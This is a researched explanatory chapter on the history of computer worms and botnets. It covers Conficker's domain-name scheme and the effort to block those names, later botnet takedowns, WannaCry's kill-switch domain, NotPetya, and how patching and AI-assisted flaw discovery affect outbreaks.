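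### Conficker's first months

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released a patch for a flaw that let an outsider take over a Windows computer without any action by its user. The patch came out ahead of the monthly schedule because attackers were already using the flaw. Conficker, which used the same flaw, appeared four weeks later. The research institute SRI was monitoring a block of unused addresses, and for most of 20 November about 3,000 infected computers an hour tried to connect to them, nearly all carrying older malware. The number began to rise at 6 p.m. and reached 115,000 an hour by nine the next morning. Even if all 3,000 had been carrying Conficker, the number doubled more than five times in those 15 hours, or once in under three hours, though Code Red had spread several times faster.

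The second version, Conficker B, followed on 29 December. It could also spread through USB sticks and shared folders with weak passwords, so it reached computers that Conficker A could not. It switched off antivirus programs and blocked security updates. One security firm estimated that 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009. Conficker infected computers in the British, French and German armed forces.

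Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, reverse-engineered Conficker A and B at SRI. Each version generated 250 domain names a day, but from different starting values, so the two lists did not overlap. Conficker A tried its whole list every three hours and Conficker B every two. If a server at one of these domains offered a program, the infected machine ran it only if its digital signature was valid. Several groups quickly worked out the formula for the names, but none of them could have used it to take over the botnet, because they could not produce a valid signature.

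Estimates of Conficker's size varied widely. By March 2009, Porras and colleagues had counted a cumulative 4.7 million IP addresses infected with version A and 6.7 million with version B, but they estimated that fewer than 1 million machines had version A at any one time and fewer than 3 million had version B. They considered the press figures too high. An employee of the antivirus firm F-Secure estimated 15 million at the peak. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, cites a count of about seven million in October 2009. The estimates differ partly because they were made at different dates while the worm was still spreading, and partly because of counting addresses rather than machines. A peak of between five and ten million machines seems most likely.

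### Registering the names first

At first, individual researchers registered Conficker's domain names one at a time. By late January 2009 a small company, Support Intelligence, was registering 500 a day, enough to cover both versions of the worm, and paying most of the fees itself. Piscitello, who worked for ICANN, the organisation that coordinates domain names worldwide, describes the arrangement as unsustainable and dependent on a single person.

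On 3 February registries, researchers, Microsoft and the FBI met in Atlanta at a conference on the security of the domain name system. Three companies ran the five domain endings used by Conficker A, so a few people could agree to block most of the names. ICANN waived its fees, which it had never done for such a purpose. Conficker B also used .cn names, so blocking those required China's help. China agreed within days, and according to some analysts it took over names that were already registered without checking who owned them. When the Conficker Working Group announced its existence on 12 February, it had registered every name the worm would generate over the next ten days. Microsoft offered $250,000 for information leading to the author's arrest and conviction.

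Most of the group were volunteers with other jobs. Every day they had to generate the lists, check them, and investigate domain names that matched real websites. One name for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of infected machines would have contacted it that day if the airline hadn't redirected the traffic to a sinkhole.

On 5 March some machines running version B began to update to a new version, Conficker C. The group then failed to register one name on 10 March and another on 17 March, and more machines updated. The Rendon Group attributes these failures mainly to human error. Nearly a million machines updated in all. Conficker B had computed over 10,000 names since the Atlanta meeting, so if these were the only two the group missed, it had blocked more than 99.9 percent of them. The worm's author could still update machines through a single missed name, because every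 infected machine tried every name on its list.

### From 250 names to 50,000

Conficker C was a direct response to the working group. From 1 April it would compute 50,000 domain names a day across 110 endings (116 by another count), most of which belonged to individual countries. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) recalls that this at first seemed impossible to overcome. ICANN had less than four weeks to reach more than 100 registries, some of which had given it outdated contact details. Some registries refused to block names without a court order. Piscitello notes that when the list changes daily, even a one-day delay can weaken the response.

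| | Conficker A | Conficker B | Conficker C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names computed per day | 250 | 250 | 50,000 |
| Different endings | 5 | 8 | 110 |
| Names each machine tried | all 250 | all 250 | 500, chosen at random |
| How often it tried them | every 3 hours | every 2 hours | once a day |
| Machines that one name could reach in a day | nearly all that were online | nearly all that were online | about 1 percent |

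Each machine with Conficker C tried 500 of the 50,000 names, so the chance that it tried any particular one was 500/50,000, or 1 percent. If the author held *m* names every day for *t* days, and each machine chose its 500 afresh each day, the share of machines reached at least once would be

1 − 0.99^(*mt*)

If the author registered one name a day, the share of machines not yet reached after *t* days would be 0.99^*t*. This falls to half after ln 0.5 / ln 0.99, or about 69 days. Symantec estimated that the author would reach a third of the botnet within a month. Adding 1 percent a day gives 30 percent after 30 days, but the formula gives 26 percent because some machines would come back a second time. The author could reach half of the machines in one day by registering 69 names.

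Even if defenders had blocked 99 percent of the domain names, the worm's author could have reached 99.3 percent of the infected machines in one day by registering the remaining 500.

Still, raising the number of names from 250 to 50,000 helped the author much less than 200-fold. Defenders had 200 times as many names to block, but missing one now exposed about 1 percent of the machines instead of all of them. If defenders miss a fixed share of the names, a machine that tries 500 will find only twice as many unblocked names as one that tries 250. Defenders also had longer to correct a mistake. Under the old scheme, almost every machine that was switched on would contact a name left open for three hours. Under the new one, each machine tried its names only once a day, so if defenders removed the author's name after six hours, only about a quarter of 1 percent of the machines would have contacted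 it. If this happened every day, the author would need some 277 days to reach half of the machines.

Symantec suggests a practical reason for the lower rate of contact. Three million machines contacting one server every few hours could have overwhelmed it unless the author had built it to handle the load.

Blocking Conficker's domain names took defenders considerable work. Afilias, which ran 15 top-level domains, had already blocked more than 300,000 names and expected to pass a million within the year, according to InternetNews's *Conficker*. Piscitello concludes that blocking names does not scale, because the worm's author can lengthen the list of names far more easily than defenders can recruit registries.

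On 1 April, after weeks of alarming press coverage, nothing happened. The Rendon Group reports that the working group had blocked all of the worm's domain names that day. This may overstate the working group's success, because according to the same study some registries regarded the blocking as illegal in their countries. Or the worm's author may not have tried to use the names, with so many people watching.

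### The peer-to-peer network

Some members of the working group suspected that the 50,000 names were a decoy. Conficker C also had a peer-to-peer network, which *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation* (2009), by the same three SRI researchers, describes. When two infected machines connected, they compared the version numbers of the programs they held. The one with the newer program sent it to the other, which checked the signature and ran it. A program given to a few machines could therefore reach all the others. The 1 percent reached through a single name would have been plenty to start with, so the 69-day estimate applies to a botnet that relied on names alone. Conficker C computed names only if its peer-to-peer service failed or had nothing to pass on.

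In the second week of April, somebody used this peer-to-peer network to distribute Conficker E. It installed a program that sent spam and another that frightened users into buying fake antivirus software for $50 to $100. Porras and colleagues wrote that defenders had no way to disrupt the network comparable to registering domain names. Conficker E deleted itself on 3 May, leaving Conficker C behind. The Rendon Group found no sign that the author had done anything since.

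The working group had split the botnet in two. The author could still reach the machines with Conficker C, but this version spread only by updating machines that already had version B, so it gained no new victims. The number of IP addresses with Conficker C fell from over a million in April to between 300,000 and 400,000 in early December. The author had no contact with the machines that still had version A or B, but they kept infecting others, and the number of addresses with these versions held steady at about six million. Members of the group considered it their greatest success that they had cut these machines off from the author, but they considered their failure to clean them their greatest failure.

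### Six years of clean-up

The sinkholes kept recording after Conficker's author had gone, so their data show how quickly people clean infected machines when no attacker is working against them. Asghari and colleagues examined the records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. To avoid counting the same machine under several addresses, they used the average number of addresses per hour. This undercounts the total, since not every infected machine contacts the sinkhole in a given hour, but it allows a fair comparison of rates.

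They fitted each country's record with logistic growth up to a peak, followed by a decline of a constant percentage per week. Models borrowed from epidemiology fitted less well in most countries, and different settings sometimes produced the same curve. Most countries reached their peak around the end of 2010, probably because the worm had by then found most of the vulnerable machines. In the median country, the number of infections then fell by 0.9 percent a week:

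1 − e^(−0.009 × 52) = 0.37

The number of machines infected with Conficker fell by 37 percent a year, halving about every 18 months. The decline ranged from 23 percent a year in the slowest countries to over 50 percent in the fastest. Nearly a million machines still had the worm after six years. That fits the estimated rate, which would reduce six million infected machines at the end of 2010 to about one million by September 2014.

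The researchers mainly wanted to know whether national clean-up campaigns helped. Germany, Japan, Australia and a few other countries had centres that collected infection data, passed it to Internet providers and gave users free tools or advice. Infections did not fall faster in these countries than elsewhere. A statistical test of the difference gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning a gap at least as large would arise by chance more than half the time. With so few campaigns to compare, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one.

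The campaigns may have failed because providers had little reason to act. German and Dutch participants said that providers received the Conficker data, but a provider might well ignore a botnet that could no longer receive commands. Two North American providers that contacted their customers told the researchers that some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon reinfected. In many countries, Conficker disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims were probably slower than average to replace their computers.

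National conditions mattered more. The use of unlicensed software and the general level of computer development together explained 78 percent of the variation between countries in peak infection levels, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. All else being equal, countries with a lot of unlicensed software had peaks about 5.5 times as high as those with little. Users of unlicensed Windows often switched off automatic updates for fear that an update would disable their copy. These findings are correlations, but they support the researchers' advice to send security updates to everyone, including people who haven't paid.

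A machine with a silenced infection remains open to other attackers. Asghari and colleagues compared Conficker's records with those of GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole banking passwords. Over six weeks in late 2014, 15 percent of the addresses with GameOver Zeus also appeared in the Conficker records. The overlap was 6 percent when they compared the records one day at a time, a method less likely to mistake different machines that used the same address for one machine. CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* put the overlap at up to 10 percent.

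### Takedowns that lasted and takedowns that did not

The GameOver Zeus botnet used a peer-to-peer network, with computed domain names as a backup. In June 2014 the FBI, police in other countries and security firms attacked both at once. They corrupted the lists of peers so that infected machines contacted the defenders' servers, and they blocked the backup domains. American prosecutors also charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev, with running the botnet, but he was never arrested. A new version without the peer-to-peer network appeared within weeks, and in 2015 Asghari and colleagues still described the contest as a tug of war. But the takedown lasted, since neither the original network nor its successor reached the original's former size again.

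Emotet spread through email attachments, and its operators sold other criminals access to the machines it infected. In January 2021 police in eight countries seized its servers, and in April they used those servers to remove the malware from the infected machines. This was more thorough than anything defenders had done to Conficker. But in November 2021 researchers found another botnet, TrickBot, installing new copies of Emotet. The cleanup had not removed the program, the skills or the customers, and the operators, or people with their code, could rent machines that were already infected instead of starting from nothing.

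The takedowns of 2025 and 2026 had similarly mixed results. In May 2025 Operation Endgame, a series of police actions coordinated by the EU police agency Europol, took down around 300 servers belonging to several malware groups, including DanaBot, which was active again by November. BadBox 2.0 infected more than ten million television boxes and similar devices, many of them before they were sold. Google sued its operators in 2025 and security firms redirected part of its traffic to sinkholes, but most owners had no practical way to clean their devices.

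In March 2026 American, Canadian and German authorities acted against four botnets at once: Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that the botnets had infected more than three million devices, such as routers and web cameras. Their operators used them for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic until it becomes unreachable. Some attacks reached about 30 terabits per second, according to the Justice Department's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets*. CyberScoop's *Justice Department disrupts botnet networks that hijacked 3 million devices* reported over 300,000 attacks and said that the operators also sold access to the devices.

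The American authorities seized domain names and servers, while Canada and Germany pursued the people responsible. An arrest followed in May, but Kimwolf survived. According to *Boîtiers Android TV* (Bada, 2026), a seventh version had been running since February, before the seizure. It used Ethereum, a public blockchain that thousands of independent computers each store in full, to look up where to get its orders. Defenders can read such an entry and target the servers it points to, but no registry or court can delete it, and the operator can replace the servers by publishing a new entry.

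Peer-to-peer networks, by contrast, have turned out to be less secure than they seemed in 2009. Sality, a botnet with no central server, lasted 23 years and infected more than 11 million devices before police, CrowdStrike and the Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs sinkholes, dismantled it on 31 August 2026. *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that CrowdStrike used the botnet's own lists of peers to permanently cut the operator off from the infected machines. The botnet was much smaller by then, with just over 15,000 machines according to TechRadar's *A botnet running for 23 years*. Shadowserver then had to work with Internet providers to find those machines and have their owners clean them.

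### The operator as a weak point

People ran most of these botnets for money, which gave defenders more to work with than the code. Operators have to rent servers, register domain names, find customers and collect payments, and each step can reveal who they are. They can also lose interest in a botnet if it attracts so much attention that using it becomes dangerous.

Conficker is the usual example of a botnet operator being frightened off, though the evidence is thin. Its author had millions of machines and adapted quickly to each defensive measure, but used the botnet only briefly, to sell fake antivirus software. Some of the people the Rendon Group interviewed thought the publicity and the reward had deterred the author from doing anything worse. Others thought the botnet was a distraction or a test, or that the author was waiting for a buyer. In 2011 police in several countries arrested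 people connected with the fake antivirus business, which had taken in $72 million. Those arrested may have been the author's customers, since the Rendon Group had found signs that the author rented out the botnet.

Arrests also depend on where the operator lives. Conficker A avoided computers with a Ukrainian keyboard, and some analysts suspected that its author lived in Ukraine and wanted to avoid breaking the law there. Bogachev stayed in Russia, where American police could not arrest him, and officials did not name anyone behind Sality. Hackers who work for a state are even harder to arrest. The Justice Department (2026) announced seizures of domain names in August when it acted against two platforms that Chinese state-sponsored hackers used to target American infrastructure. Phillips (2026) reports in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks* that in November the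 department seized the domain names behind Gootloader and removed the malware from more than 100 servers. Gootloader had been linked to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims.

GameOver Zeus stayed down although its alleged operator remained free, while Kimwolf kept operating after an arrest. An arrest is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a lasting takedown. The two botnets that returned under their old names were Emotet and DanaBot, and in both cases somebody still had the code and a reason to rebuild.

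A worm can keep spreading without its operator. Arresting Conficker's author in April 2009 would not have stopped its spread, because every infected machine already had all it needed to infect others. The author released the last known update that month, and infections in most countries kept rising until about the end of 2010.

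## WannaCry, patching and the decline of large outbreaks

A botnet takedown leaves every infected machine open to other worms that use the same flaw, while a patch fixes the flaw itself. Patching is the nearest thing computers have to vaccination, and it is probably one reason large worm outbreaks became rare after 2005. Yet in May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers within hours, through a flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

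### How a patch resembles a vaccine

Like a vaccine, a patch has to be in place before the infection, and it also helps unpatched machines, because a patched machine can't catch the worm and pass it on. Epidemiologists use the same threshold, 1 − *d*/*K*, to work out how many people to vaccinate.

A patch is better than a vaccine in some respects. Vaccines fail in some people and can wear off, and somebody has to manufacture and inject every dose. A patch permanently removes the flaw from every machine that installs it, and the software maker can copy it to millions of machines at almost no cost. But a vaccine may give partial protection against related strains, while a patch works against only one flaw, so the patch for Code Red was useless against Slammer.

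Unlike a vaccine, a patch also gives information to the attacker. By comparing a program before and after the update, an attacker can find the flaw and then attack people who haven't updated. A patch also doesn't cure a machine that is already infected. In *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security firm Sophos, Mackenzie points out that a computer infected with WannaCry before it was patched will go on attacking others.

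### The leaked exploit

WannaCry spread through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed an exploit for it, called EternalBlue. Microsoft patched the flaw on 14 March 2017. Quartz's *Inside the digital heist that terrorized the world* notes that Microsoft didn't credit anyone with finding it, though it credits someone in nearly all its updates. Exactly a month after the patch, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a large collection of hacking tools, including EternalBlue.

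WannaCry began to spread at about 8 a.m. UTC on Friday 12 May, without needing any action by the user. On each new machine it encrypted the files, demanded $300 to restore them, and attacked other computers on the same network and at random Internet addresses. Halstead and Righetti attribute it to North Korea, which apparently wanted the money.

Most of the worm's victims had a system that Microsoft still supported, and could have installed the patch. Mackenzie reports that more than 97 percent of detections came from Windows 7, rather than the older Windows XP, which many people at first blamed and for which Microsoft no longer issued patches. *WannaCry* (2017) describes tests by the security firm Kryptos Logic in which the worm's exploit crashed Windows XP machines or did nothing, and never infected them.

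### The effect on the NHS

The best-documented victim is the National Health Service (NHS) in England. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that the worm affected at least 80 of the 236 trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. At 34 trusts, it locked staff out of their devices. The other 46 had not reported an infection but shut down systems as a precaution or depended on a trust that had reported one. WannaCry also infected 595 general practices.

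Hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,494 appointments, a figure extrapolated from 6,912 recorded cancellations. Those recorded included at least 139 urgent referrals for suspected cancer. Five trusts had to send emergency patients elsewhere. Nobody reported harm to a patient, and no NHS organisation paid the ransom.

The NHS's central IT body had sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install the patch, but nobody had a formal way to check whether they did. The IT body had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack. None had passed, and it had no power to make them fix the problems it found. Even without the patch, trusts could have kept the worm out by setting their firewalls to block the traffic it used.

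The response had some of the same problems as in 1988. Many trusts had lost their email to the worm or switched it off, so central instructions did not reach them, and staff exchanged information over WhatsApp on their own phones. But patching went quickly under pressure, and by Sunday evening 44 percent of general practices had the necessary updates.

Of the 34 infected trusts, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England. NHS England believed this was because the worm reached them first, before somebody stopped it that afternoon, and not because their security was worse than elsewhere.

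### The domain name that stopped it

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at Kryptos Logic who wrote under the name MalwareTech, was on holiday that week. MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) describes how he came home from lunch at about 2.30 p.m. and got a copy of the worm from another researcher. When he ran it on a test machine, it tried to contact an unregistered domain. He registered the domain and pointed it at a sinkhole. He did this routinely and had registered several thousand such domains in the previous year.

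Hutchins did not yet know what the domain name was for. Each copy of WannaCry first tried to contact it and shut down if it got an answer. Otherwise, the copy encrypted the machine's files and began attacking other machines. The researchers were confused for several hours. An analyst at another company could not get the same copy to run, and one of Hutchins's staff concluded that registering the name had set off the encryption. Hutchins settled the matter by running the worm twice. It encrypted the test machine only when it could not reach the domain.

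Halstead and Righetti put the registration of the kill-switch domain seven hours into the outbreak. The National Audit Office puts it in the evening, which is when Hutchins learned that he had triggered the kill switch.

He believes that the check was a badly designed attempt to avoid analysis. Some of the isolated systems in which researchers run malware answer requests for any domain, including unregistered ones. Malware can therefore request an unregistered domain and quit if it gets an answer. Another malicious program, Necurs, tries five random names and quits only if they all lead to the same address. WannaCry always tried the same name, so once that name was registered, every copy that got an answer quit as if it were being analysed. Mackenzie also considers this explanation more likely than a deliberate emergency stop, though only the worm's authors know.

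Kryptos Logic disputes that Hutchins stopped the worm by accident, since finding and registering such domains was his job. That is fair, and a less systematic researcher might have taken days to register this one. But registering it worked only because the worm's creators had made an error that no defender could have planned for. Registering a single domain had never stopped Conficker, which didn't need one to spread.

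The defenders also had to keep the domain reachable. Attackers flooded the sinkhole with traffic, at first from Mirai, a botnet of web cameras and similar devices. If the server had failed, WannaCry would have resumed. Some network operators seem to have blocked the domain because malware was contacting it, which left their machines exposed to encryption.

### What the edited copies did

Hutchins warned on 13 May that anyone could remove WannaCry's domain check and release the worm again. Edited copies appeared within days. Some looked for a different domain, and Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered one such domain on 15 May. Another copy, which surfaced on 14 May, ignored the domain, but its encryption component was corrupt, so it could spread but not encrypt files.

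That copy and related versions largely replaced the original program. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos blocked 5.1 million attempts to infect its customers' machines, and only 40 involved the original. Mackenzie found 12,481 different versions and obtained 2,725, which accounted for nearly all the attempts. All 2,725 bypassed the check and had a corrupt encryption component.

WannaCry skips computers that already have it, so a harmless copy of the worm protects an unpatched computer from the destructive original. Infection with a mild strain of a germ can protect against a severe one in much the same way. Mackenzie warns against relying on this, because the computer remains vulnerable to any other malware that exploits the same flaw.

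This is also an unusual case of something like natural selection in a worm. People made the changes, but nobody appears to have planned which versions would survive. The original stopped when it reached the domain, and a version that encrypted files would have prompted its victims to clean their machines. A version that kept running after reaching the domain and didn't encrypt files could spread unnoticed for years.

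The original had not died out either. According to a researcher Mackenzie quotes, the domain prevented about 60 million encryptions in June 2019 alone.

It is hard to say how far WannaCry would have spread without the check. Kryptos Logic recorded contacts from about 727,000 addresses in two weeks, and estimated that two to three million machines were infected after the registration but escaped encryption. Halstead and Righetti use a doubling time of 1.2 hours. At that rate, the total would have grown from 230,000 to two million in another four hours and to 24 million in eight. That doubling time can't describe the whole outbreak, since a single infection would have become only about 57 in seven hours. The worm must have started on thousands of machines or grown faster at first. Growth would also have slowed as vulnerable machines became scarce and administrators disconnected others, so the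 worm would probably have had millions of victims, but probably not hundreds of millions.

### NotPetya and the machines that had the patch

On 27 June 2017, six weeks after WannaCry, hackers working for the Russian state released NotPetya in Ukraine. It got into companies through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian accounting program, and then spread inside their networks. It displayed a ransom demand, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid.

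NotPetya used EternalBlue too, but by then the patch was 105 days old and WannaCry had made it well known. The worm could also spread to patched computers, because it collected passwords and other login credentials from the memory of each infected machine and used them to log in to others. These logins looked like an administrator's. One unpatched machine could therefore be enough to infect a company's whole network if someone with wide access had logged in to it.

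Patches don't protect against stolen passwords, or against guessed ones like those the Morris worm used, because neither is a software flaw. Defenders instead have to limit what each account can reach and divide networks into separate parts.

The attackers aimed NotPetya at Ukraine, where about three quarters of the infections occurred, but it spread abroad through companies with offices there. The Danish shipping company Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in its Ukrainian business, and the worm spread from that computer through the company's network. NotPetya even damaged companies in Russia.

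### The record of 17 worms

Halstead and Righetti examine a dataset of major cyberattacks between 1998 and 2023, compiled by Tom Johansmeyer, a cyber insurance researcher. Of the 17 worms in it, 13 date from 1999 to 2004 and only four came later: Storm Worm in 2007, Conficker in 2008, and WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017.

The dataset includes only attacks that hit a significant number of companies and that somebody publicly claimed had caused more than $800 million in damage. Halstead and Righetti don't trust most of those claims, and neither does Johansmeyer. The dataset gives $65 billion for the SoBig worm of 2003 and $67 billion for MyDoom in 2004, with no explanation of how anyone arrived at them. Estimates for SoBig at a single congressional hearing in 2003 ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. One source puts the damage from Melissa, an email worm of 1999, at over $1 billion, but the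 figure in the worm author's plea agreement was more than $80 million. Many of the dataset's figures came from consultancies, which may have gained from exaggerating. Where sources disagreed, Johansmeyer used the highest figure.

The estimates for the two worms of 2017 are better supported, but still not firm. For NotPetya, Halstead and Righetti rely mainly on a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues, who added up $1.8 billion in losses reported by eight companies outside Ukraine. Crosignani and colleagues also compared those companies' customers with similar firms that had no link to a victim, and found that the customers' revenue was $7.3 billion lower than expected. The total, $9.1 billion, is about $12.4 billion in 2026 money. It may be too high, because competitors probably made some of the lost sales, or too low, because it leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies. A second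 method starts from a Ukrainian minister's claim that NotPetya cost the country 0.5 percent of its annual output, and gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti settle on about $10 billion.

Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous study of WannaCry's worldwide cost. Multiplying its 230,000 infections by NotPetya's cost per machine gives about $4 billion, which should be an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. Their best guess, based on published costs to English hospitals, is about $1 billion, but that method is very sensitive to its assumptions. If losses everywhere had been proportional to the NHS's, the total would be between $4.4 billion and $68 billion, depending on which estimate of the NHS's costs one uses. About $1 billion for WannaCry and $10 billion for NotPetya are reasonable orders of magnitude, and would make them perhaps the most expensive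 cyberattacks ever. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions released in 2017 could have cost around $100 billion.

The decline in large outbreaks is very probably real. A dataset that selects worms by unreliable damage claims could show a false decline, for instance if consultancies stopped publishing such claims, but Halstead and Righetti see no reason why the claims should have become more or less exaggerated over time. Infection counts, which do not depend on the damage claims, show that many early worms were large. Worms also became harder to write. One study estimated that ILOVEYOU, an email worm of 2000 that infected about 50 million computers, took one person two weeks to write, and that Sasser, in 2004, took two months. Halstead and Righetti think that WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a year of work by people with the skills of a state agency.

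### Why large outbreaks became rare

Microsoft began releasing patches on a regular schedule in 2003, in response to worms. In 2004 it made updating the default in Windows XP, and the share of users with an up-to-date system rose from 5 to 90 percent. Patching 90 percent of the machines vulnerable to Code Red would, by the growth equation, have reduced *K* from 1.8 to 0.18 per hour. The worm would have needed 58 hours instead of seven to infect half of the remaining machines. It would still have spread, because if each machine took a day to clean, *K*/*d* would have been 4.3, above the threshold of 1. But defenders would have had more than two days to react, and there would have been a tenth as many victims.

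Patches had been available for all the best-known network worms since 2001:

| Worm | Patch | Outbreak | Days between | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 26 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 23 | 359,000 |
| Slammer | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 | at least 75,000 |
| Sasser | 13 April 2004 | 1 May 2004 | 18 | 500,000 to 1 million |
| Conficker | 23 October 2008 | 20 November 2008 | 28 | probably 5 to 10 million at its peak |
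| WannaCry | 14 March 2017 | 12 May 2017 | 59 | about 230,000 before the domain was registered |
| NotPetya | 14 March 2017 | 27 June 2017 | 105 | about 670,000, on weak evidence |

Conficker is the main evidence against giving default updates too much credit. It came four years after the change, yet it was larger than any other outbreak in the table, partly because many users of unlicensed Windows had switched updates off.

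Mail filtering fits the record better than patching does. Ten of the 13 worms from 1999 to 2004 spread at least partly by email, compared with one of the four in the next 19 years. Worms that could spread without user action also became rarer, but less so, falling from four in the first period to three in the second. The numbers are small, but the difference is large enough to suggest a cause specific to email. Microsoft introduced a new filter in 2003 and said a year later that it stopped over 90 percent of unwanted mail. A filter that removes nine in ten infected messages cuts a worm's reproduction number tenfold, just as patching 90 percent of machines does.

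Firewalls probably explain part of the decline in the other worms. In August 2004 an update to Windows XP turned on a built-in firewall by default, so a worm could no longer reach most home computers just by trying their addresses. But a firewall at the edge of a network doesn't help once a worm is inside. Conficker could get past one on a USB stick, and NotPetya arrived with an accounting program.

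Another possibility is that attackers lost interest in worms. A worm attracts police attention in many countries at once, can infect computers in the attacker's own country, and leaves a ransomware gang with thousands of small victims to negotiate with. It may also earn little. The Conversation's *How WannaCry caused global panic* reports that WannaCry had collected less than $100,000, while CryptoWall, ransomware that attracted far less attention, made $325 million. Emotet still got through mail filters long after 2005, but its operators did best when nobody noticed the infections.

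This explains the behaviour of professional criminals better than that of the people behind many early worms, who seem to have wanted to show off their skill or cause disruption. Such people presumably still exist, and the Shadow Brokers' leak accidentally tested whether they lacked the will or the means. Two major worms appeared within eleven weeks of EternalBlue becoming public, after more than eight years without any in the dataset, which suggests that a shortage of powerful exploits had been holding attackers back. But both worms came from states. Amateurs had the same exploit and launched nothing comparable, so they must have lacked something else as well, or run out of time before most machines had the patch.

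The dataset ends in 2023 and consists mainly of worms that attacked Windows computers. None of these explanations applies to Shai-Hulud, which has spread since 2025 through software packages that programmers choose to install. Automatic updates can even help such a worm spread by downloading an infected new version of a package.

### Patches and exploits in 2026

AI has helped people find far more software flaws. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 newly published vulnerabilities in 2026 by 13 November. A separate count was 97,664, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A VulnCheck researcher attributed most of the increase to AI-assisted searches.

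Microsoft fixed 1,413 flaws in October, as Kovacs (2026) reports in *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*. Its previous record for an entire year was 1,261. The journalist Brian Krebs (2026), in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, says that the total for the year so far is over 4,000 and that Microsoft attributes the volume to language models. Companies often test each update before installing it, in case it breaks other software, and security teams are struggling to keep up. It would be hard to advise companies to skip the tests after the CrowdStrike failure.

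Attackers use only a small fraction of these flaws. Krebs reports that only 26 Microsoft flaws had appeared in 2026 on the US government's list of vulnerabilities known to be under attack. VulnCheck says attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of all flaws, and that this share has stayed stable. But at a constant share, twice as many flaws means twice as many exploited flaws, or about 1,400 instead of 700.

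Google's researchers use a much narrower count but also find an increase, from 127 exploited vulnerabilities in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They attribute the rise to attackers quickly exploiting flaws that already had patches, rather than to a surge in flaws unknown to the software makers. They think attackers may be using language models to compare old and new versions of a program and work out what a patch fixed. One of the experimental AI worms used newly published security advisories in a similar way.

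How much faster exploits help an attacker depends on how fast people patch. If the number of unpatched machines halves every *h* days, the share still vulnerable after *t* days is

2^(−*t*/*h*)

Roughly twelve weeks after the patch against Conficker was released, about 30 percent of Windows computers still lacked it, which corresponds to a half-life *h* of about 48 days. At that rate, 43 percent of machines are still vulnerable 59 days after a patch's release, when WannaCry arrived, and 96 percent are vulnerable after three days, only about twice as many. If automatic updates reduce *h* to five days, 0.03 percent of machines are vulnerable after 59 days, but 66 percent still are after three days. Real patching doesn't follow such a neat curve, since some machines update within hours and others never do. Even so, fast exploits would undo much of what automatic updating has achieved since 2004.

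So far, AI seems to have helped defenders find flaws more than it has helped attackers use them. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that view from a VulnCheck researcher in July. But the flaws still need to be fixed. VulnCheck reviewed the public record of Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding flaws in other people's software with AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), 217 flaws were marked as fixed, about 4 percent of the total, and Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Many of the reports may be recent, and maintainers can work through a backlog. Until they do, attackers with similar models can find the same flaws.

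### Devices that never get a patch

All of this depends on a patch eventually reaching the machine. In May 2017 about 5 percent of the NHS's computers and medical equipment still ran Windows XP. Some of these XP systems were inside MRI scanners, which only the manufacturer could update, and the NHS told the National Audit Office that manufacturers' support was often poor. WannaCry infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the total. Hospitals disconnected other devices to protect them.

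Software makers can extend support. Microsoft issued a patch for Windows XP immediately after the outbreak, three years after it had stopped routinely patching that system. It has also postponed the end of free security updates for Windows 10 twice, most recently to October 2027. But somebody still has to install the updates. The computers on which Sophos blocked WannaCry in 2018 and 2019 lacked a patch that was around two years old, and those that Mackenzie's team checked by hand had received no other updates in that time either.

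Cheap routers, cameras and television boxes are harder to keep patched. Many have no automatic updates, their makers may stop supporting them or go out of business, and their owners seldom think of them as computers. Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of these devices in 2016 by trying default passwords, so patching software flaws would not have been enough to stop it.

An owner who can't patch a device can replace it or isolate it from the rest of the network. Replacing an MRI scanner is very expensive. Isolating it is cheaper, but hospitals that did so in 2017 could no longer send scans to the doctors treating the patients.

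## Counter-worms, remote removal and disconnecting networks

Each machine's owner is normally responsible for patching and cleaning it, but many owners do neither. Since 2003, outsiders have several times changed such machines without asking the owners. Some were vigilantes who wrote their own worms, and others were police officers with a court's permission. Researchers have also considered a more drastic step, disabling whole networks, as a last resort against a rogue AI.

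### Welchia

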